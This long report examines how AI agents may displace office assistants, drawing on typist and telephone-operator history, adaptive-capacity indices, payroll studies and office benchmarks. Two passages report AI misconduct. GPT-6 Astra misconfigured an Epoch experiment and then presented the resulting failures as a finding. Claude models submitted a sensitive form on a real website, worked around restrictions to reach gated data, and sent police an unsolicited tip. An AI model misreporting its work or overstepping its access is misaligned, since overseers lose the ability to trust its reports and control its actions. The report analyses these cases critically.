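Women's employment grew for most of the period when typing jobs were disappearing. The share of American women in the labour force rose from 43 percent in 1970 to 60 percent in 1999, then fell slightly. Typing had brought large numbers of women into offices, and by 1950 nearly half of women working outside farming had white-collar jobs, up from about a fifth in 1900. Their daughters and granddaughters stayed in education longer and entered other work.

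Women born in 1890 averaged a little over 8 years of education, and those born in 1925 averaged nearly 11. Women have earned more bachelor's degrees than men every year since the early 1980s, and many used them to become nurses, accountants, lawyers and managers.

Few of the women who lost typing jobs could have entered these professions. A rise in the total number of working women can hide what happened to them. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 women work in 1985, 100 of them as typists, and all the typing jobs disappear over the next twenty years. During that time, 300 women retire at the usual age, including 60 of the typists. Another 30 typists find other work, and 10 lose their jobs in their fifties and never work again. Meanwhile, 400 younger women start work, none as typists. The town now has 1,090 working women, 9 percent more than in 1985, and the ten who never worked again hardly affect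 the total.

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews research showing that older workers fare worse after losing a job. According to the economist Henry Farber, workers aged 55 to 64 who lost jobs were 16 percentage points less likely to find new ones than those aged 35 to 44. After mass layoffs, workers over 50 had lasting employment losses, while younger workers had almost none. Older workers were also less likely to retrain or move.

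Some of this reluctance to retrain is sensible. Suppose a course costs $30,000 in fees and lost wages and raises pay by $3,000 a year. It pays for itself after ten years, so it is an excellent choice at 25, a doubtful one at 50 and a bad one at 58. Employers make a similar calculation about training a new recruit they expect to retire soon.

A 50-year-old typist in 1985 had probably finished school in the early 1950s, and the fastest-growing jobs often required a degree or a licence. The equivalent worker today is an assistant in her early fifties who has worked for one employer for a long time. If their employer cuts their jobs, a 63-year-old colleague can retire, but she cannot draw a Social Security pension until she is 62. Attrition protects older assistants only if the cuts come when they are ready to leave.

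### Who could find other work now

AI exposure measures ignore such differences between people. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study published in January, combines exposure with a measure of adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software development and financial management. Another 6.1 million are in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, and about 5.2 million of them (86 percent) are women.

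The index combines four facts about each occupation.

| Component | How Manning and Aguirre measure it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles, less unsecured debt | Raises it |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to the skills that other occupations use | Raises it |
| Local job market | Workers per square mile where people in the occupation live | Raises it |
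| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | Lowers it |

They put the four on a common scale by measuring how many standard deviations each occupation is from the average. They then take a simple average of the four and convert it to a rank. A score of 14 means that the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 14 percent of American workers.

| Occupation | Workers | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity |
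|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23 |
| Receptionists | 965,000 | 58% | 30 |
| Legal secretaries | 155,000 | 75% | 37 |

Executive assistants are not among the fifteen highly exposed occupations with the lowest scores. Legal secretaries are the most exposed of the five groups in the table but the best placed to move.

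The skills measure is the most interesting part of the index and, for assistants, probably the weakest. For each occupation *i*, Manning and Aguirre compare its skills with those of every other occupation *j*, and give more weight to occupations with many jobs and good prospects:

T(i) = Σ [jobs(j) × similarity(i, j) × (1 + growth(j))] ÷ Σ [jobs(j) × (1 + growth(j))]

Growth is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection for 2024 to 2034. Suppose an assistant could move into only two occupations with a million jobs each, office work with a similarity of 0.9 and care work with a similarity of 0.5. Her score is 0.70 if neither grows or shrinks. If office work shrinks by 10 percent and care work grows by 10 percent, her score falls only to 0.68.

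The score hardly changes when the jobs most like the assistant's are also shrinking. Most jobs an assistant could easily move into are also in offices, and the Bureau already expects many of them to decline. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from local job losses, and that the index works best when someone loses a job while related occupations remain stable. If AI agents reduced hiring of secretaries, receptionists and office clerks at the same time, many people with middling scores would also have trouble finding work.

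Scores for whole occupations also hide large differences between individuals. A 30-year-old secretary with savings in Chicago has better prospects than a 57-year-old secretary without savings in a small town, but both get a score of 14. The index weights its four components equally, which is simple but arbitrary. The researchers built the index in several other ways, and clerical jobs still came out as highly exposed with little capacity to adapt.

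State capitals and college towns have the largest shares of these vulnerable workers, because governments and universities employ many clerks. But the share varies only modestly, between 3.1 and 5.2 percent in nine out of ten metropolitan areas, so a programme for these workers would have to reach nearly every town.

### Why one count is 6.1 million and another 3.3 million

In the version of the paper published in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Manning and Aguirre find 3.3 million workers with high exposure and low adaptive capacity, or 2.5 percent of their sample. The other version finds 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent. The book version covers 300 occupations and 91.9 percent of the workforce, while the other covers 356 occupations and 95.9 percent.

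The cut-off is a more likely reason for the gap than the difference in coverage. A sample with 4 percent fewer workers would normally lose about 4 percent of the vulnerable ones, not nearly half. A worker counts as having low capacity if the occupation's score is below 25, and three large occupations make up about 5 million of the 6.1 million. Two of them, office clerks at 22 and medical secretaries at 23, are only just below the cut-off.

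Judging from the published scores, the count of vulnerable workers would fall by 2.5 million, to 3.6 million, if office clerks alone scored 26 instead of 22. The total is therefore sensitive to small changes, and adding or removing occupations, or revising the data on savings or skills, would shift every rank slightly. General secretaries, at 14, are far enough below the cutoff that they would probably still count as vulnerable, so for assistants the ranking is more useful than the total.

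### Young workers since 2022

The best current evidence on new entrants comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The August 2026 edition covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

They divide occupations into fifths by AI exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 percent of its starting level instead of 110). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. There was no comparable gap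 among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent.

The gap comes from hiring, as it would in a decline through attrition. Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in them did not leave or lose their jobs any faster than others. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Young people's employment has been flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

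The payroll results differ from the history of telephone operators in part because the two studies measure different things. Among the operators, the women already in the job suffered most and newcomers did well, but only because the newcomers found other work. The number of young operators fell by well over half, much more than anything in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure employment within exposed occupations. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2 percent. Experienced workers have been safer than the operators were because firms have so far cut hiring instead of closing whole departments overnight.

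Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, in both the payroll records and national surveys. Employment in highly exposed jobs has also fallen more steeply for young women than for young men, because more young women work in the declining occupations. But women in the most exposed occupations include lawyers as well as legal secretaries, and Manning and Aguirre's scores suggest that the lawyers would find another job much more easily.

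Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not give a separate result for assistants, but some of their checks cover similar jobs. Among occupations in which few people have degrees, those most exposed to AI lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. Experience may therefore protect office workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. The pattern also holds in jobs that are hard to do from home, where the exposed jobs include receptionists, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and bank tellers.

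### Interest rates and other explanations

Interest rates were already rising when ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make firms cautious about hiring, which hurts beginners first. The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that this could explain much of the pattern.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea by adjusting for how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates. Construction, for example, responds strongly but has little exposure to AI. Young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and the adjustment reduced the gap only to 17.8 points. The researchers also point out that the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

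This answer is good but incomplete. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies and offices, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The timing is stronger evidence, because it is hard to see why those rises would still be reducing the hiring of young office workers, and nobody else, in 2026.

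Education is a more serious difficulty. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and something other than AI, such as lost learning during the pandemic, may have damaged the market for young graduates. But AI may also do best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The true figure could be anywhere between 9 and 18 points.

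The gap also began to move before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had fallen back to about where they were in 2018 and 2019. They have since fallen another 17 points, which a return to normal would not explain. Economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler find that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found an effect of AI, so the disagreement probably comes from the data.

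Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the ADP sample grew 13 points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. In the American Community Survey, which is national, the gap was only 2 points, too small to be statistically significant. ADP's clients are larger than average, and young people who are not hired there may find jobs at smaller firms.

The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They differ for education, health and public administration, where ADP's records show exposed jobs for young people doing slightly worse than the least exposed jobs, while the national survey shows them growing 25 points faster. About half of that lead disappears without the Census Bureau's recent changes to its population weights. The difference matters for assistants because so many of them work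 in healthcare. A school leaver seeking a first assistant job may still have a much better chance at a hospital than at a bank.

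## Where AI agents differ from earlier office machines

Dial telephones took over one task in one industry, and many young women who would have become operators found office work instead. AI agents can do parts of nearly every office job, which may leave displaced assistants with fewer jobs to move into. Agents also improve within months, and they can send messages and spend money without a person operating them. Any of these differences could make the typewriter and the telephone exchange poor guides to what will happen to assistants.

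### The work that earlier machines left behind

Earlier office machines carried out steps that someone could specify exactly in advance, such as adding a column or retyping a stored page. Assistants kept the work that nobody could specify that way, such as judging whether a letter mattered, finding the right paper, wording a reply and scheduling a meeting for four busy people. Software can now attempt all of this, because language models can read and write and agents can operate other programs.

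Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, argue that AI agents that plan their own steps threaten whole jobs. Earlier studies assumed that automation takes over tasks one at a time, while a person still decides what to do next and handles exceptions. These agents do much of that deciding and handling too. In the paper's example, agents close a company's monthly books at 80 percent of a bookkeeper's quality, and one reviewer catches the errors of fifty agents. The company would then have little reason to keep its bookkeepers for the remaining tasks.

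A reviewer who works 160 hours a month has just over three hours for each of the fifty sets of books. That is enough time if errors are easy to spot, but far too little if finding one means redoing the accounts. The argument therefore depends on how well agents do the work and how hard their mistakes are to find.

### Test scores on office work

*EmailBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 206 scenarios involving email, calendars and contacts. To arrange a meeting from an email thread, an agent may have to find the messages, identify the participants, check when they are free, create the event and follow up. If it identifies the wrong person, it then checks the wrong calendar.

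AI agents' scores on office tests have risen. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) reports that agents scored 47 percent on OfficeBench, a 2024 test of work that runs across several office programs. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 72.6 percent for its GPT-6 Astra model on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer. The two tests are different, so the gap between the scores is only a rough sign of progress. OpenAI says Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, which are all tasks that human assistants do.

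*Workspace-Bench 1.0*, published in May, describes a persistent weakness in agents, which were good at clicking through menus and calling other programs but struggled severely with large collections of scattered documents. A human assistant who has kept the files for ten years knows which of three contracts was signed. Models have improved since May, so the weakness may be smaller now.

Test instructions also tend to be clearer than a manager's. One of the hardest scheduling tasks in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) is to find the day with the most free time in the first five days of March and book a two-hour strategy session. The agent can find the right day from the calendar alone. But if a finance director keeps time free before a board meeting, the emptiest day could be the worst choice. *OptionWorld* (2026) comes closer to an assistant's job. Its agent looks after a user's affairs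 over many simulated days, with access to records and preferences but no list of tasks, so it has to work out what needs doing. When it sends a message, it gets credit for the result only if later feedback confirms that the message worked.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives models its own staff's work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In another round, published in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard.

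A score of 65 percent does not mean a model has done two-thirds of the job. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. In October, GPT-6 Astra set up a small experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An office agent could make the same kind of mistake by reporting that nobody is free on Thursday when it had access to only half the calendars.

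The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement or a feel for the house style. Computers left bookkeepers with similar work that needed judgement, which is a good reason to think that agents are less of a break with the past than their range suggests. But the range of tasks that models do well is growing. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. In Sassone's study of the 1980s, charts took senior marketing staff more than a day a week.

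Epoch's tasks are research work, so a model that fails them might still book travel reliably. In ordinary offices, the measured effects of AI are smaller than people have hoped or feared. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month experiment in 66 firms in which office workers with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. That is 5 percent of a 40-hour week, and much of the time saved probably went to people who already answered their own mail.

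Agents might also create coordination work. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) suggests that if AI greatly increases some kinds of output, firms may need more coordination and decisions. Typewriters similarly increased paperwork, but firms in 1900 had to hire people to handle the extra paper, while agents can do some of the extra coordinating themselves.

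### Scoring whole jobs

Gupta and Kumar turn their argument into a score for 236 occupations in five American metropolitan areas. They take each task in an occupation and multiply four numbers:

score = Σ (weight of the task × AI capability × workflow coverage × adoption)

Capability measures how well AI can do the task. Workflow coverage measures how far an agent could finish it without handing over to a person, and it falls by 25 percent, for example, if the task involves negotiation or counselling. Adoption is the assumed spread of agents in that region by a given year, which follows an S-shaped curve:

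adoption = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (year − t)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the steepness and *t* is the date of fastest growth. For the San Francisco area, Gupta and Kumar set these at 0.92, 0.85 and early 2024, which gives adoption of 0.84 in 2027. They call a score of 0.35 or more "moderate risk". The table gives their results for office and administrative occupations, with the adoption figures calculated from the formula.

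| Region | Assumed adoption, 2027 | Average score, 2027 | Occupations at 0.35 or more, 2027 | Occupations at 0.35 or more, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco area | 0.84 | 0.38 | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| Seattle, Austin, Boston | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0% | 74.5% |
| New York | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |

In every row the average score is about 0.455 times the assumed adoption, so the differences between regions come entirely from the adoption curves. A small gap in the average becomes a jump from 0 to 78 percent because the cut-off falls between 0.30 and 0.38. Gupta and Kumar find that only 2.5 percent of all 236 occupations in the San Francisco area pass the cut-off by 2027 with a flatter curve, compared with 87.3 percent with a steeper one. A curve fitted to the share of job advertisements that mention AI is flatter still, although those advertisements reflect demand for AI workers, not the use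 of agents.

In Gupta and Kumar's model, no occupation reaches the "high risk" line of 0.65 by 2030, which they take as a sign of gradual change. This result follows largely from their inputs, since even complete adoption would raise the highest 2030 score only from 0.47 to about 0.52. The model is meant to capture what is new about agents, but it holds their capabilities fixed through 2030. The capability numbers rest partly on tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

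Adding workflow coverage also changes little. The scores rank occupations much as an older index of AI exposure does, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be an identical ranking. Their correlation with actual changes in employment between May 2023 and May 2024 was −0.04, which is close to zero. Gupta and Kumar say it was too early to see an effect, and predicted a correlation stronger than −0.15 for the following year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the necessary figures in May 2026, so anyone can check the prediction.

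The evidence from industries is weaker than it first appears. In the second quarter of 2025, employment in finance, law and business support was 0.6 percent lower than a year earlier, while health care employment was 3.6 percent higher. Health care is the only low-scoring industry in the comparison, and an ageing population would make it grow even without AI. The study's design can rank occupations under stated assumptions, but it cannot estimate how many assistants will lose their jobs.

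### Where displaced assistants could go

The scores are more useful for comparing the fields an assistant might move to, because every occupation in a region gets the same adoption figure. These are the results for the San Francisco area, where Gupta and Kumar assume adoption is fastest.

| Field | Average score, 2027 | Occupations at 0.35 or more, 2027 | Occupations at 0.35 or more, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
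| Legal | 0.42 | 100% | 100% |
| Business and finance | 0.40 | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.38 | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| Sales | 0.38 | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| Health care practitioners | 0.36 | 65.2% | 98.9% |
| Health care support | 0.33 | 15.8% | 57.9% |

An assistant who moves to a bank's back office, a law firm or a sales team is no less exposed by this measure. Health care support, which includes nursing assistants and home care workers, is the least exposed field. The average scores probably understate its advantage, because the coverage penalties depend on keywords. A task loses 40 percent of its coverage score for physical presence only if its description contains a word such as "lift" or "on-site". As a result, doctors in preventive medicine score among the twenty most exposed occupations. When Gupta and Kumar tried a broader list of phrases, the share of tasks with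 a penalty rose from 14 to 25 percent.

The growing jobs closest to an assistant's are also in health care, but they are adding few positions and are exposed to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects 35,300 more medical secretaries and 13,800 more medical records specialists over the decade, a total of 49,100. It also projects that general, executive and legal secretaries, customer service representatives, claims adjusters, procurement clerks and credit clerks will lose a combined 225,700 jobs. Medical records specialists pass Gupta and Kumar's threshold in San Francisco as early as 2026, and medical secretaries were slightly more exposed than general secretaries in the Brookings study of adaptive capacity.

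Health care as a whole is adding far more jobs than that, many of them in home care. An assistant can do home care without a degree, but it is physically harder and would use little of her office knowledge. Nursing uses more of her skills with people but requires years of training and a licence.

AI agents may also create new kinds of office job. Gupta and Kumar list seventeen, such as one reviewing agents' output and another redesigning office routines around agents. Early in 2026 the job site Indeed had about 1,500 American vacancies for "AI Reviewer" and 1,460 for "AI Workflow Designer". Office and administrative support, by comparison, has about 1.7 million openings a year. The new jobs could multiply, as typing jobs did, but there is no good way yet to predict by how much.

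Those 1.7 million openings are the best reason to think displaced assistants may still find work. The Bureau projects that the group will lose about 75,000 jobs a year, less than a twentieth of the openings. A displaced assistant can still find a job in a shrinking occupation as long as employers fill most of their vacancies.

AI agents threaten displaced workers' chances of finding similar work in a way that dial telephones did not. Neighbouring towns often switched to dial years apart, so an operator who lost her job in one could look for the same work in the next. Employers everywhere can now buy the same agent on the same day. If they all leave vacancies unfilled at once, there will be fewer of the jobs that displaced office workers usually move into, just when the most people need them.

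### Improvement in months

The machines that replaced AT&T's local operators between 1919 and 1978 changed slowly, while OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and a successor by November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the successor as better at professional work and at operating a computer, and cheaper to run. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 percent.

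Epoch's combined index of many AI tests also shows quick gains. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 in late October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and its successor scored 174 less than three weeks later (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But a high score on a general index does not guarantee that a model can do a particular job. In November, the index's two top models were tested on Epoch's own work and still fell short of what Epoch expects of its employees.

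Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Word processors became much cheaper in the late 1970s, but each office still had to buy new machines to benefit. An office that already pays for an AI agent may get a better one overnight through a software update.

The main reply to the argument is that offices do not reorganise that quickly. Only about a quarter of American firms reported using AI this autumn, and running costs still matter despite falling prices. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* cites a survey in which 49 percent of companies named the cost of running models as the main obstacle to using more agents. Fast improvement can even cause delay, since a manager who expects a much better agent by spring has a reason to postpone redesigning the office around the current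 one.

It also becomes harder to know what agents can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI research tasks, where it is hard to develop tests fast enough to keep up with the models. An employer deciding which of an assistant's tasks to give to an agent has a similar problem and far fewer resources for testing.

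*From Clerks to Agentic AI* (Yu and Li, 2026) offers evidence that firms adjust slowly. It compares three waves of automation in American finance, which it dates roughly as computers from 1985 to 2000, index funds from 2000 to 2015, and AI since then. Index funds follow a list of shares by rule instead of paying someone to choose them. Revenue per employee rose from one wave to the next, even after adjusting for inflation.

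Yu and Li study the AI wave at five firms. Four are banks (JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, State Street and BNY Mellon), and the fifth is S&P Global, which sells credit ratings and financial data. They count terms such as "machine learning" and "autonomous agent" in each firm's annual reports and divide by report length. They compare each firm with itself over time, after removing changes common to all five. When a firm wrote more about AI, it managed more assets per employee but earned less revenue per employee. Its labour cost per employee barely changed, and Yu and Li conclude that AI reorganises work before it reduces labour costs.

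The last result is weak evidence about jobs, because cost per employee can stay level or rise while jobs disappear. If a bank has 900 professionals who cost $120,000 each and 100 assistants who cost $50,000 each, the average is $113,000. If the bank dismisses every assistant, the average rises to $120,000. To look for lost assistant jobs, a study of this kind would need the number of assistants, and annual reports rarely include that number.

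Yu and Li acknowledge other limits. Word counts measure how much firms write about AI as well as how much they use it, and banks write these reports for investors, who may like to read about it. They call the five-firm study a pilot and its results associations. Their forecast that middle-layer staff, who coordinate information between others, will come under the most pressure is plausible, but they have no data that tests it. Comparing the three eras also doesn't isolate the effect of technology, since finance went through mergers, new rules and rising share prices as well. The comparison can show that output per worker has grown for decades, but not how much of the growth came from machines or what happened to the clerks.

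The speed of job cuts matters to assistants mainly because retirements and other departures can replace dismissals only if the cuts are slow enough. About 10.4 percent of assistants leave the occupation each year. If agents eventually halved the need for assistants and employers stopped hiring, departures alone would complete the cut in a little over six years. If the cut took three years, 28 of every 100 assistants would leave in that time and employers would have to dismiss another 22.

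### Authorising and checking

Someone had to read, sign and mail a typewritten letter, so a person always had a chance to catch mistakes. An AI agent with access to a mailbox and a company card can write a letter, send it and pay for the courier without anyone checking it first.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, during tests and internal use, Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access code. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing "I may have information regarding this case". Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it has since restricted internet access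 during testing. These cases don't show how often such actions happen in ordinary office use, which an employer would also want to know.

Firms already limit what people can do on their own, through spending caps and second signatures, and they can limit agents in the same way. *OptionWorld* has one tool for actions the agent can reverse and another for actions the user has confirmed, and it instructs the agent to ask before making commitments that depend on the user's preferences. A new assistant works in roughly the same way in the first month. These rules work only if the agent follows them, however, and in some of Anthropic's cases Claude found a way around a restriction. Limits that the email or payment system enforces are safer than instructions to the agent.

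Checking every action would waste much of the time that agents save. A check that always catches mistakes is worth making if the chance of a mistake times the cost of the mistake is more than the cost of the check. A two-minute check costs $1 if an assistant paid $30 an hour does it and $3 if a manager paid $90 an hour does.

| How often the agent errs | An assistant should check if a mistake would cost more than | A manager should check if a mistake would cost more than |
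|---|---|---|
| 2% of actions | $50 | $150 |
| 0.2% of actions | $500 | $1,500 |

At the higher error rate, it would make sense for an assistant to check most travel bookings and all payments to suppliers, while at the lower rate only the expensive bookings would be worth checking. The need for checking therefore protects assistants' jobs less as agents improve.

The number of jobs also depends on how long it takes to check an agent's work. If an agent carries out 100 actions a week for each manager and an assistant spends two minutes checking each one, the checks take 3 hours and 20 minutes per manager, and one assistant could cover twelve managers in a 40-hour week. If each check takes ten minutes because the assistant has to ask around to find out whether a meeting can move, one assistant could cover only two or three.

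Software could do some of the checking, but GPT-6 Astra failed to recognise its own setup error in Epoch's October test, which is a reason for caution. A manager can also check the agent directly, and she probably has to approve anything costly anyway.

### Trust, discretion and presence

Many assistants hope that personal relationships will protect their jobs. An executive has to trust whoever reads her mail, an experienced assistant knows what not to repeat, and someone has to be there when a visitor arrives early or a colleague is in tears. *The Irish Times* similarly argues that people who predict rapid automation underestimate what other people's jobs involve.

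The argument that the social side of the job protects assistants has some force for executive assistants. Top executives kept their assistants through fifty years of office software, while middle managers lost theirs. But executive assistants hold only about one in seven assistant jobs. General assistants hold more than half, and they often serve a whole team, and few people on it would confide in them. A 1986 report expected the social side of the job to protect secretaries in general, but it did not.

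Not all office support work requires physical presence. In 2024 a quarter of office and administrative support workers did some of their work at home, and 14 percent did all of it there, according to official figures that Gupta and Kumar reproduce. Physical presence probably matters most for the quarter of assistants who are medical secretaries, because patients arrive in person and are often worried or confused. But if agents process the insurance payments, a clinic may need fewer people than it employs now, only enough to staff the desk.

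People can also shift their trust to software. *Need or Reputation?* reports that people already use AI tools, including Gemini in Gmail, to draft and revise sensitive business messages. The study itself covers a more delicate part of an executive assistant's work, deciding whose request gets through. It examines how a person's region, national income and academic status affect the decision when a language model is the gatekeeper. A human gatekeeper has favourites too, but the boss can notice and correct one person's habits. A bias in a widely used model would affect every office that relies on it, and the people it turned away would rarely know.

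Assistant jobs can also disappear even when every executive keeps an assistant they trust. If three executives each have a trusted assistant, and agents take over enough of the work for one of those assistants to serve all three executives, the other two assistants lose their jobs.
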